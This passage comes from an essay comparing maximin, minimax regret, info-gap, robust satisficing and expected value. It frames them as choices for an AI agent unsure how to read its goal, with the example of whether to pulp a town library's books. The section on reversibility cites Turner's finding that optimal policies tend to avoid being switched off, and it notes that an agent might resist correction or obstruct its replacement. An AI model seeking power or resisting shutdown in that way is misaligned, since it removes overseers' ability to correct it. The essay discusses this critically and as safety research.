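| 5 | 50% | 60% | misses at once | S |
| 7 | 30% | 20% | misses at once | P |

The agent stores the books if its target is between 4 and 6, and pulps them if the target is above 6. A higher target leaves less room for error in the agent's guess, which favors the option that looks best under that guess.

### Is info-gap maximin under another name?

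The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long argued that info-gap is a version of Wald's maximin. *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011) proves this using a game against Nature. For a fixed option and target, the player names a distance α, and Nature then picks any reading within that distance. If the option misses the target under that reading, the player's payoff is minus infinity, and otherwise it is α. The player's best guaranteed payoff is the largest distance at which Nature cannot make the option miss, which is exactly h(a). For S with a target of 5, the player names 60%. The same method turns any requirement that must hold for every possibility in a set into a maximin problem. Sniedovich concludes that Ben-Haim's statement to the contrary, in his 2006 book on info-gap, is "demonstrably erroneous".

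Info-gap's defenders reply that the two methods need different information. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes a paper on scheduling in car electronics, which argues that minimax needs a known worst case and info-gap does not. According to *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, a page on Sniedovich's website, Ben-Haim also distinguishes between an "observational" and a "behavioral" difference. Sniedovich calls this a diversion from the plain question of how the two formulas are related.

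Sniedovich is right on that question, since the proof is valid. But the payoff in his game is a distance, while an ordinary maximin agent looks at scores, and the two can choose differently. In the library case, maximin on the scores chooses L, and info-gap with a target of 5 chooses S. Info-gap's defenders are also right that someone who knows what result she needs, but not how wrong her estimate might be, can use the method without first deciding how much error to guard against. That helps less in the library case, where the agent already has three readings and can see each option's worst score.

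Sniedovich's other objection seems more damaging. He argued in an earlier paper that info-gap examines only the neighborhood of the estimate and is therefore unsuitable for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be badly wrong. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, he also disputes the claim of Schwartz and colleagues that the rule finds the option that succeeds most widely, arguing that the model handles only small disturbances around an estimated value. The library agent can run into this problem. If its best guess is copies and its target is 5, every option misses the target even if that guess is right, so info-gap can't recommend anything. Yet P scores 10 under both of the other readings.

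### Counting the size of a miss

Info-gap also ignores what happens after an option misses the target. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) proposes a method that takes this into account. The method is meant for a planner with limited data, such as the at most 52 observations in a year of weekly records. A plan that is optimal for those observations will usually do worse on new ones. The standard remedy, robust optimization, guards against the worst case among all probability distributions within some distance of the data. But the planner has to choose that distance, which has no obvious meaning to her.

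Long and colleagues ask her for a target cost instead, somewhat worse than the lowest cost she could have achieved on past data. They then look for the plan with the smallest number k such that, for every possible distribution,

expected cost − target ≤ k × distance from the data

The number k is called the plan's fragility. The plan must meet the target if the future resembles the data, but it may miss by more the further the future departs from the data.

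Long and colleagues give the example of a company that must stock several locations before it knows the demand. Each unit costs 1 in advance or 2 in an emergency. There are ten locations, each with demand of up to 100, and the planner guards against a total demand of 400. Under robust optimization, the company orders nothing in advance, because in the worst case the demand appears wherever it has put too little stock. If all ten locations then need 100 units each, the company pays 2,000 instead of 1,000. Long and colleagues prove that their method always orders some stock in advance. In their simulations of this kind of problem and of investment portfolios, its plans performed better on new data by several measures.

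With texts as its best guess and a target of 7, the library agent now stores the books (S) because that option is less fragile than P. Info-gap chose P because it can tolerate a larger error than S before it misses the target. But if the town cares only about copies, P misses by 7 and S by only 4. These are their fragilities, because in this example the miss is largest relative to the distance from the best guess when that guess is completely wrong. For any target of 4 or more, the method amounts to applying maximin to the options that reach the target under the best guess.

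Long and colleagues can measure distance from data, but the library agent has no sample of what the town wants, and no measurement will show whether the copies reading or the access reading is further from the texts reading. If the agent instead counts the readings under which a result is good enough, it needs neither a best guess nor a distance, but it still has to decide what counts as good enough.

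### Where to draw the line

The next table shows how many of the three readings each option satisfies under different standards.

| Good enough means | P | S | L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | S or L |
| Score of at least 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | L |
| Score of at least 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | P or S |
| Score of at least 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | P or S |
| Score of at least 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
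| Regret of at most 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | P |
| Regret of at most 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | P or S |
| Regret of at most 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | S |
| Regret of at most 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | P or S |

Any of the three options can win, depending on the standard, so whoever sets it has a lot of power over the result. Some standards reproduce other rules. A minimum score of 4 is the highest that any option can meet under every reading, so the option that meets it is the maximin choice. A regret limit of 3 is the lowest that any option can meet under every reading, so it gives the minimax regret choice. With a regret limit of 0, the rule counts how many readings rank an option first, and P wins.

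Ties are common because a count over three readings can take only four values. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and choosing among the remaining options on other grounds, such as dominance. Neither P nor S dominates the other, but S has the lower maximum regret.

No option scores more than 4 on copies, so if the minimum score is above 4, no option is good enough under that reading and the agent chooses as if it were not on the list. The agent may then pulp every book, even though the minimum sounds neutral. A regret limit can't exclude a reading in this way, because the best option under each reading always has a regret of zero.

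One remedy is to set a standard for each reading in its own terms. People who care about copies might accept any outcome in which the books still exist, while people who care about texts or access might accept any outcome with good scans. S is then good enough under all three readings. Changing the zero or unit of a column makes no difference, because the standards describe outcomes instead of numbers. The town may also find it easier to say which outcomes it would accept than to say how many texts are worth one copy. This is the clearest advantage of robust satisficing over maximin and minimax regret when the readings share no scale. The advantage depends on somebody being able to set the standards without already favoring an option.

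### Does a count amount to a probability?

A drawback of counting readings, which maximin and minimax regret avoid, is that splitting one reading into two can change the choice even when nothing about the town has changed. With a regret limit of 2, P and S tie. If the agent splits access into access for adults and access for children, and both score the options as before, P is good enough under three readings and S under two, so the agent pulps the books. If it instead splits copies into bindings and paper, S wins by three to two.

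The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad see a deeper problem behind this. Advocates of robust satisficing usually say that nobody has the probabilities needed to maximize expected value. But a claim that one option does well in more cases than another requires some way of measuring "more", and that measure may itself be a probability. The connection is exact for one early criterion from operations research, which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972. They judged a decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open, and noted that this equals the average score if every plan is equally probable and each scores 1 or 0. In the library with a regret limit of 2, P scores 0, 1 and 1, and the average of two thirds equals its count of two out of three.

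Some versions of robust satisficing count probability distributions instead of futures, preferring an option whose expected result is good enough under a larger share of the distributions that fit the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad recall an objection of Savage's that applies here. Someone who is 50% confident that the right probability of an event is 0.2, and 50% confident that it is 0.6, can average these to get a single probability of 0.4.

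They reply on behalf of the robust satisficer that a measure is a probability only if exactly one of the things measured is true. When the evidence is vague, perhaps no single distribution is the right one, and the whole set is the right response to the evidence. A measure over parts of the set then doesn't indicate which distribution is correct. They admit that this reply may not persuade everyone and that it fails for futures, since exactly one future will happen. For futures, they find it harder to answer the charge that robust satisficing covertly relies on probabilities.

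Mogensen and Thorstad leave aside different measures of value, for simplicity, so they don't say which side of this line a goal with several readings falls on. It depends on why the goal has several readings:

- If the council meant one particular thing, exactly one reading is correct, as with futures. An equal count then treats the readings as equally probable. An agent that claims to have no probabilities for them is not entitled to it.
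- If the council never considered the question and nothing settles what its words imply about pulped books, no single reading is correct. The reply then works, and the count is not a hidden probability. But the agent still has no reason to treat copies as one reading and not two, so the result remains arbitrary for a different reason.
- If different townspeople hold the different readings, the agent can count people. Suppose 50 residents care about copies, 20 about texts and 30 about access. With a regret limit of 2, S is good enough for 70 of them, and P and L for 50 each. Splitting copies into bindings and paper divides the same 50 people and changes nothing.

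The agent may also not know which of these situations it is in. According to an info-gap FAQ from Technion (2015), Ben-Haim's university, equal probabilities should not be treated as an expression of complete ignorance, and an info-gap model fits infinitely many probability distributions without singling one out. Info-gap therefore avoids the objection that it hides a probability assumption, but it relies on a best guess and a measure of distance from it, which are no easier to justify for readings than equal weights.

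### Readings as voters

Even if the agent may count readings, it could count those under which an option is best instead of those under which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend "good enough" by analogy with elections, treating each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Counting the distributions under which a policy is best resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite, whereas counting those under which it is good enough resembles approval voting, in which each voter may name every acceptable candidate.

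Plurality voting suffers from vote-splitting. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot offers two mixes, one with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may divide evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who like one mix would presumably approve both. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote-splitting matters even more for policies than for candidates, because an analyst can divide a policy into as many versions as she likes.

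The argument carries over to readings of a goal because it concerns the options, not the voters. Suppose the library can scan its books in two ways before pulping them, one slightly better for texts and the other slightly better for access. When there was only one version of pulping, it was best under two readings. Now each version is best under only one, so both tie with L. With a minimum score of 5, both versions are still good enough under two readings, and L under one. Approval voting protects the agent from someone who pads the list of options, but not from someone who pads the list of readings, because duplicated readings are like extra voters.

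### Good enough compared with what?

Mogensen and Thorstad also disagree with Lempert and his colleagues about how to define "good enough". In an approval vote, adding a candidate can't turn an existing loser into a winner, as long as voters keep the same standards. A regret limit breaks this condition because regret depends on the best available option. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, such as income per person above a certain level.

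The sealed vault from the previous section, which scores 10 on copies and almost nothing on texts or access, shows the problem. With a regret limit of 3, S is good enough under three readings in the original table and P under two, so S wins. Adding the vault leaves S 7 points short of the best score on copies, so S fails under that reading and ties with P. An excellent option for preserving the copies has therefore made the agent more likely to pulp them. With a limit of 2, the vault turns a tie between P and S into a win for P. If an option instead needs a score of at least 4 to be good enough under a reading, L wins with or without the vault.

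Lempert and his colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight than the menu problem. They add that regret is a poor way to recognize a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

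These are good arguments when one measure of value applies throughout, as income per person does in their example. The menu problem remains when a goal has several readings, but the recommended solution is harder to apply. A fixed minimum score means little when the zero of each column is arbitrary, and in the library example any minimum above 4 removes the copies reading from the decision. Mogensen and Thorstad's case against regret therefore holds for a goal with several readings only if somebody can set a separate standard for each. The argument about catastrophes suggests a way to start setting these standards, because people can often name an outcome that would be a disaster under a given reading, such as losing the only copy of a text, without putting a number on it.

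Mogensen and Thorstad think the strongest obstacle to their defense is that beating plurality voting doesn't make approval voting the best method, and some other methods need no standard of "good enough". One such method compares the options in pairs and looks for one that beats each of the others under a majority of readings. In the library example, P beats both S and L under two readings out of three, and the agent would pulp the books without anyone having to decide what counts as good enough. This method uses only the order of the scores within each column, so changing a column's zero or unit doesn't affect it. But it still counts readings, so if the list contained three versions of the copies reading, L would beat both of the others by three to two.

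## Does avoiding the worst case mean keeping options open?

People who don't know what will turn out to matter are often advised to prefer acts they can undo. An agent that does this can still recover if it has guessed its goal wrongly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the function and lose little, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

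Turner developed this advice into a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns a reward for its task, minus a penalty for every action that changes how well it could still pursue other goals. For each of a set of auxiliary reward functions, the agent compares the best score it could still earn after the action with the best it could still earn after doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to the average size of the difference. If the auxiliary goals were the library's three readings, pulping the books would lower the best attainable score on copies from 4 to 0. In simulated worlds, the method made agents cautious but still effective, even when the auxiliary functions were random.

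Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing often recommend the same cautious acts, but they compare only scores, and the library's scores don't record whether the agent could change its mind. Minimax regret chose S (scan and store) because its regrets were small, not because the books would still exist. The scores for S assume that the books stay in storage for good. L, which has been treated as doing nothing, commits the library to leaving everything as it is, for example through a covenant that the town can't revoke. L therefore rules out a scanned library as firmly as P (scan and pulp) rules out reopening the shelves. We can tell whether the rules favor keeping options open only when the agent can choose between committing now and committing later.

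### What waiting is worth

Economists studied this choice in connection with wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea of quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) also studied the subject in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

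Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops in the first period has no choice left in the second. The second-period benefits are uncertain during the first period, but the planner will know them by the time the second starts.

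Suppose that in the second period preserved land will be worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and developed land will be worth 6. Preserved land is worth 5 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn will develop it. A planner who waits can keep the land if it turns out to be worth 9 and develop it otherwise, which gives an average of (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. The difference between 7.5 and 6 is the quasi-option value. Developing at once is worthwhile only if it earns more than 1.5 extra in the first period. With B(0) and B(1) for the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, the general formula is

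quasi-option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the best average result of choosing before it. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative. A planner who hears the news first can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it.

Quasi-option value can arise without pessimism or a dislike of risk. The planner in this model maximizes expected value and waits because new information may change the decision. Fisher stresses that a planner who would learn nothing by waiting gains nothing from it. The case for flexibility also has exceptions when the planner chooses how much to invest instead of whether to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from Resources for the Future, reports that uncertainty and learning favor flexibility more widely than economists had recognized,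 but not if the planner is very unwilling to accept uneven benefits over time.

### Waiting at the library

Now suppose the library agent can wait to choose P, S or L until the town council decides what it meant and names the right reading. Waiting lowers the score by c points under every reading. The agent will then choose L if the answer is copies, and P if it is texts or access.

| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Lowest score | Average | Largest regret |
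|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 4 |
| S: scan and store | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| L: leave all as it is | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 6 |
| Wait, then choose | 4 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | 4 − c | 8 − c | c |

An agent that minimizes regret waits if c is below 3, because S is its best option without waiting. An agent that maximizes expected value with equal probabilities waits if c is below 1.33. That threshold is the quasi-option value from Fisher's formula, with readings in place of the uncertain benefits of land. A maximin agent signs the covenant at once if c is above 0, because L already guarantees a score of 4 and no answer from the council could raise the score on copies above that.

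So the most pessimistic rule gives the least reason to keep options open, and minimax regret gives the most. This order holds for any probabilities, not just equal ones. The expected regret of S is always a weighted average of 1, 2 and 3, so an agent that maximizes expected value will never give up more than 3 for the council's answer. The limit is in fact 2, because the lottery between P and S has an expected regret of at most 2 under every reading. The agent would give up the full 2 if it thought copies and access equally likely and ruled out texts, because P and S would then each average 5, while choosing after the answer would average 7.

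Robust satisficing falls somewhere between, depending on the regret limit. Waiting has the same regret under every reading, so it is good enough under all of them or none. With a limit of 3, S is good enough under all three readings, so waiting can't be good enough under more. With a limit of 2, no immediate choice is good enough under more than two readings, so the agent waits if c is at most 2.

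Maximin is indifferent to the answer because of the scores in the copies column. If the sealed vault is available again, with its score of 10 on copies and almost nothing on texts or access, the best available score is 10 under every reading, so waiting guarantees 10 − c. A maximin agent still chooses L if it has to commit now, but it prefers to wait if c is below 6. Minimax regret has the same threshold, while an agent that maximizes expected value with equal probabilities waits if c is below 3.33. Keeping the vault available is therefore useful if the agent will learn what the town meant, even though the vault is a poor choice before then.

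### If the answer may never come

The council may not reply. Suppose it names the right reading with probability q, whichever reading that is, and otherwise the agent has to choose without help. The best choice in that case is S, so the largest expected regret of waiting is

c + (1 − q) × 3

Under minimax regret, the agent waits if c, the points it loses by waiting, is below 3q, where q is the probability that the council replies. If that probability is 50%, waiting is worth up to 1.5 points. If the agent instead maximizes expected value and gives the readings equal probabilities, c must be below 1.33q. Under both rules, keeping the option open has value only because the council might reply.

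The threshold is the same if the agent can wait repeatedly. Waiting until the council replies takes 1/q rounds on average, for an average loss of c/q, which is less than 3 exactly when c is below 3q. After each round without a reply, the agent faces the same table, so here it has no reason to abandon its plan, though an agent using minimax regret doesn't always stick to its plan.

But the agent has to know q, the probability that the council replies. If it has no idea what q is and plans for the worst case here too, it must allow for q = 0. The largest regret of waiting is then 3 + c, so the agent stores the books immediately, however small c is. An agent that always plans for the worst case can therefore refuse to keep its options open because it assumes that doing so will be useless.

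The practical difficulty is that q depends on why the goal has several readings. If the council meant one thing, it can say so, but if it never considered the question, it has to form a view and may not agree on one. If the readings belong to different groups of townspeople, waiting won't reveal which is right, though it might give the groups time to settle on a compromise.

### When minimax regret makes the irreversible choice

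If no answer is coming, minimax regret may recommend the one act that the agent can't undo. Suppose a point on the copies reading counts half as much as a point on the other readings. The copies scores become 0, 1.5 and 2, and the largest regrets are 2 for P, 3 for S and 6 for L, so the agent pulps the books. An agent that preferred reversible acts would store them, because it could still bring them back. That option doesn't reduce the regret of storing them if nobody will ever tell the agent to bring them back.

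Allowing the agent to choose at random has a similar effect without any change to the scores. The lottery that minimizes its largest expected regret pulps the books one time in three. Randomizing also makes waiting less attractive, since the agent now waits only if c is below 2. If c is 2.5, an agent that isn't allowed to randomize waits for the council's answer, while an agent that is allowed to randomize acts immediately, with a one in three chance of pulping the books before the council answers.

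An irreversible act can also be the best way to learn. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning. But the councillors might discover what they care about only when they see an empty shelf. Suppose the agent could scan and pulp a tenth of the books, and seeing the gap would settle the question. The agent would then do the right thing with the rest, so if each book contributes equally to the scores, its regret would be 0.4 under copies and zero under texts and access. That is much better than the maximum regret of 3 from storing everything, and better than any wait that lowers the score by more than 0.4. The advice to avoid irreversible acts would rule out this trial, although the trial would protect most of the library.

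### Acting now and correcting later

So far the agent has asked before acting. A designer could instead let the agent act and correct it later. Turner worked out what this does for worst-case regret, using a measure that he calls proportional regret:

proportional regret = (V* − V) / (V* − Vmin)

V is the value of the agent's policy under a given reward function, V* is the value of the best policy, and Vmin is the value of the worst. The result runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Turner wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the reward function. In the library example, this means dividing each column's regrets by the gap between its best and worst scores, as Lockhart proposed for moral theories. The largest regrets are then again 0.6 for S and 1 for P and L. On this scale, the agent would wait for the council's answer if c were below 2.4.

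His first result concerns an agent that never learns anything about its goal. If the list contains a reward function and its reverse, every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half under one of them. This is the earlier half-range result expressed on his scale. A list that lets the reward in each state vary freely between two limits always contains such a pair, as long as the agent has a meaningful choice to make.

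Turner then adds a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with the best one for the true reward function after t steps. He admits that this is optimistic, because no supervisor could do it for every possible goal, and an agent might resist correction or move out of reach. Suppose that, when the correction comes, the agent is always somewhere from which it can certainly return to its starting point within k steps. Then its proportional regret, under any reward function whatever, is at most

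1 − γ^(t + k)

where γ is the discount factor. At worst, the agent wastes the t steps before the correction and the k steps it takes to go back, and afterwards it does as well as it could have done from the start. With a γ of 0.99, the bound is about 10% if these steps total 10. At 69 steps it passes one half, and the guarantee no longer improves on the figure for an agent that never learns. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards and can get from any situation to any other, the bound is zero, because a temporary mistake makes no difference in the long run.

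Among the worst-case results, this one most strongly supports the reversibility advice, since the agent doesn't need to know which reward functions are plausible. It only needs to be able to go back and to have a supervisor who knows which one is correct. But the guarantee fails if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives. Turner gives the example of a fork with no way back, where one feasible reward function favors the left branch and another favors the right. He states that no policy can then avoid the maximum worst-case regret, however soon the supervisor steps in.

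The library has such a fork if the agent must either pulp the books or sign the covenant today. Pulping has a proportional regret of 1 under the copies reading, and signing has a proportional regret of 1 under both the texts and access readings. If the council explains tomorrow what it meant, the agent can't restore the books or revoke the covenant. Choosing by a fair coin flip would lower the maximum expected proportional regret to one half, but the agent would still take one of the two irreversible actions.

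The advice to keep options open also differs from the worst-case rule at the fork. Turner observes that one branch seems to destroy fewer options than the other, so someone following the advice would take it. Proportional regret gives no reason to prefer that branch, because the worst case is equally bad on both. He concludes that worst-case regret is too restrictive in worlds with irreversible choices, even with a perfect supervisor, and he abandons it. In his later model, the agent maximizes its average performance over a range of plausible goals until a person tells it the right one. A branch that leaves more goals within reach then scores higher on average, much as preserved land does in Fisher's model.

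His conclusion depends on a very broad list of reward functions, or at least on a choice with no compromise option. With three readings and the option of storing the books, the library agent can keep its largest proportional regret to 0.6 without any correction. The worst case is a more useful guide when the list is short and a compromise is available, but the agent then also has less need for a rule about reversibility.

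### Two games about an endangered species

Economists once hoped that a worst-case rule would justify keeping options open. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, used game theory to support a safe minimum standard, under which society avoids driving a species to extinction unless the cost of saving it is unacceptably large. Extinction is irreversible and nobody knows what the species might have been worth, so guarding against the largest loss seemed to favor preservation.

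Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, withdrew that support. They found two equally plausible games against nature, one in which the rule that minimizes the largest loss preserves the species and another in which it recommends extinction. It isn't hard to construct such a pair. Suppose that developing a rare plant's habitat earns 2 points and that an epidemic without a cure costs 10. In one game the plant would cure the epidemic, but nobody knows whether the epidemic will come. In the other the epidemic is already here, and nobody knows whether the plant cures it:

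| Option | Game 1: no epidemic | Game 1: epidemic | Game 2: plant cures it | Game 2: plant is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Develop | 2 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Under maximin, the agent preserves the plant in the first game, where the lowest score is 0 for preserving it and −8 for developing its habitat. In the second game, the lowest scores are −10 and −8, so the agent develops the habitat. In the worst case, the epidemic does the same damage either way, and developing scores 2 points more.

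The two games differ only in one column, where the "plant is useless" scores are each 10 lower than the "no epidemic" scores. Maximin chooses differently in the two games because it violates Milnor's condition of bonus invariance. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safeminimum standard*, makes this objection to maximin and recommends minimax regret instead, which chooses preservation in both kinds of game. In the table, the largest regret in either game is 2 for preserving and 8 for developing. Palmini adds that the result depends on how much society gives up by not developing. If developing the habitat were worth 6 points, the largest regrets would be 6 and 4, and minimax regret would choose extinction.

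The safe minimum standard still had defenders after its first argument failed. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, defend it partly as a matter of fairness to future generations, who will bear most of the uncertainty. They compare the present generation to a trustee. Under American trust law, people who manage property for others should take fewer risks than they might with their own, and should put protecting the assets ahead of making them grow. An agent that looks after a town's library is in much the same position, so it has a reason, independent of the worst case, to hesitate before pulping the books. But Bishop and Scott also treat the standard as a "soft constraint", which a high enough cost can override. In an analysis, it serves to show how much the present generation would have to pay for full protection.

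### Where the advice misleads

An agent often knows which acts it could undo long before it can score them all, so keeping options open is a useful shortcut. This advice comes closest to minimax regret when several readings are serious contenders, the agent is likely to get an answer, and delay does little harm compared with the regret of guessing. Maximin agrees with the advice mostly by coincidence. A maximin agent with its zero at the status quo tends to leave things alone, and things left alone can usually still change later. But given a small reason to make the status quo permanent, it will do so, as with the covenant. For robust satisficing, the link depends on what the agent counts. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta count the acceptable plans that a decision leaves open, which directly measures how well it keeps options open. Counting the readings under which an act is good enough has no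 such connection to the advice.

Delay can also close off options. Suppose the paper is so brittle that waiting a year loses 1 point on the copies reading and 5 on each of the others, because pages crumble before anyone has scanned them. The largest regret of waiting is now 5, and the agent does better to scan and store the books at once. Acting also keeps more of the town's options open than waiting does, so advice to keep options open is not advice to do nothing.

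The agent also needs to know whose options it should protect. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's own options open, partly by avoiding being switched off, since an agent that can't act can't achieve much. Keeping its own options open is therefore not evidence that an agent is careful about other people's goals, and a library agent that protected its own options might obstruct a council that wanted to replace it. This is one reason it matters that Turner's penalty counts both gains and losses in what the agent could achieve. In one of his test worlds, the penalty discouraged agents from increasing their power as well as from destroying things. In the library case, the agent should protect the council's ability to decide about the books, including the ability to take that decision away from the agent.

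## Should the agent put probabilities on the readings instead?

The rules for choosing without probabilities have enough problems that the agent might do better to estimate the probabilities. Rough estimates may be enough. If the library agent thinks the texts and access readings are equally likely, it maximizes expected value by pulping the books (P) when the probability of the copies reading is below about 45%, storing them (S) when it is between 45% and 75%, and leaving everything alone (L) when it is above 75%.

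### Savage's argument for probabilities

Savage held that a person deciding alone always has some probabilities to act on. He based this on an argument he published in 1954. As Halpern and Leung summarize the result, an agent whose preferences satisfy several axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, with some utility function and some probabilities. The axioms include completeness (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitivity (its preferences don't go in a circle). The agent need not have thought about probabilities beforehand.

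The sure-thing principle is the axiom that rules out worst-case rules. Savage's example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing. It follows that if two acts have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them.

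Many people break this rule in a problem that Daniel Ellsberg devised. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but they prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair differs from the first only in that yellow also wins. No probability for black explains both preferences. Maximin does, because red has a one-third chance of winning however the other balls divide, while black may have no chance. "Black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" may have only a one-third chance.

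Minimax regret ranks the bets in each pair equally, so it doesn't share this dislike of unknown odds. But it breaks the sure-thing principle in other cases. In Beukman and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to solve the ordinary mazes did as badly in the T-shaped ones as an agent that hadn't. Under the sure-thing principle, the T-shaped mazes shouldn't affect the choice between the two agents, so the one that solves the ordinary mazes is preferable, but minimax regret ranks them equally.

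How well the principle applies to a goal depends on why the goal has several readings. If the council meant one thing, only one column of the library table counts, and the businessman's reasoning applies. If different townspeople hold the readings, every column counts, and the agent may care how the losses are spread among the groups, which the principle doesn't allow for.

Savage's theorem also assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever the facts are. But a pulped library is worth 0 under the copies reading and 10 under the texts reading, and each reading has its own unit. As with the weights on regret, raising a reading's probability then has the same effect on the agent's choices as enlarging its unit, so we can't infer the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

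Probabilities make planning easier. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, point out that an agent with probabilities over its possible reward functions can average them into one and use any ordinary planning method on it. Computing a minimax-regret policy can be very hard.

### Abandoned plans and unwelcome information

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, criticized maximin in a series of posts about Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that supposedly has no probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he describes a tennis match that has already finished. You know that one player was certain to win, but you don't know which. A bookmaker lets you bet on either player at generous odds. An agent that plans for the worst refuses, even at odds of a billion to one, because whichever player it picks may be the loser.

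Minimax regret does no better here. Suppose a correct bet wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1. The largest regret from refusing to bet is $2. The largest regret from betting on either player is $3, because the agent could lose $1 and miss the $2 that the other bet would have won.

Either agent can escape by tossing a fair coin to pick the player, which gives an expected gain of 50 cents whoever won. But once the coin has picked a player, the agent has to bet on that player, which it considers unacceptable, so it abandons its plan. It would rather have a friend toss the coin and place the bet, and it would pay the friend up to 50 cents not to reveal the result. An agent that maximizes expected value never pays to avoid information, since, like Fisher's planner, it can ignore the news. The other agents need to commit to the whole plan beforehand, as in the library lottery.

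### Is a worst-case rule really cautious?

Soares also argues that maximin doesn't provide the caution that attracts people to it. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B:

| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) |
| B | win $2 | win $10 |

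Suppose a player has no probabilities for the boxes but trusts the odds inside them. The lowest average is $3 for A and $2 for B, so maximin chooses A, and the player loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. Minimax regret chooses B, whose largest regret is $1, compared with $5 for A. But minimax regret also uses averages within each box, and with some other numbers it would choose the same gamble. A library agent that guards against misreading its goal may likewise take large risks with the scanner.

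According to Soares, an agent's utilities should already reflect its caution. Suppose you can take $100 for certain or gamble on a thousand-sided die, winning $101 unless it shows a 1 and losing $898 if it does. The gamble is worth a fraction of a cent more on average, but Soares would take the $100 because, to him, the likely extra dollar doesn't make up for the risk of losing $898. If the amounts were units of utility, he would take the gamble, since they would already include the pain of losing.

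This is a good argument when the chooser has one utility function. For the library agent, the argument implies lowering the score for pulping in the copies column if losing the books would be terrible. But someone would have to know how terrible that is compared with losing the texts, which the readings leave open.

Soares would ask anyone who uses maximin, "Why ain't you rich?" and point to the money he won in the same games by betting according to the probabilities. He accepts that maximin may be a useful heuristic for people, who are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. But if nobody ever learns which reading of a goal is correct, nobody can measure the winnings.

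### From facts to moral theories

In their book on moral uncertainty, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord extend expected value from facts to moral theories. They weight an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the person's confidence in that theory, then add up the results. A driver slows down at a blind corner because somebody may be there, even if the road is probably empty. Similarly, a person might avoid an act that is probably fine but may be seriously wrong.

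When the readings have no common unit, the agent can rescale each reading's scores to have the same variance before adding them. In the library example, equal probabilities then give averages of 2.96 for P, 2.79 for S and 2.13 for L, so the agent pulps the books. If the readings only rank the options, the agent can use the Borda rule, which gives an option one point under each reading for every option it beats. P earns 4 points, S earns 3 and L earns 2. Pulping wins under both methods because two of the three readings favor it and the agent trusts all three equally.

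### Where do the probabilities come from?

The agent might have no basis for assigning the readings equal probabilities, and a small difference in probability can change what expected utility recommends. In Halpern and Leung's example of the robot with the cupcakes, expected utility recommends opening the box if the two possible heights of the stairs are equally likely. It recommends going back if the higher stairs have a probability of 0.51, and carrying on if the lower stairs do.

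A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, answers the complaint that any exact probability is arbitrary. It says that the complaint confuses two questions, because the evidence may support one probability better than the others even if people have no procedure for finding it.

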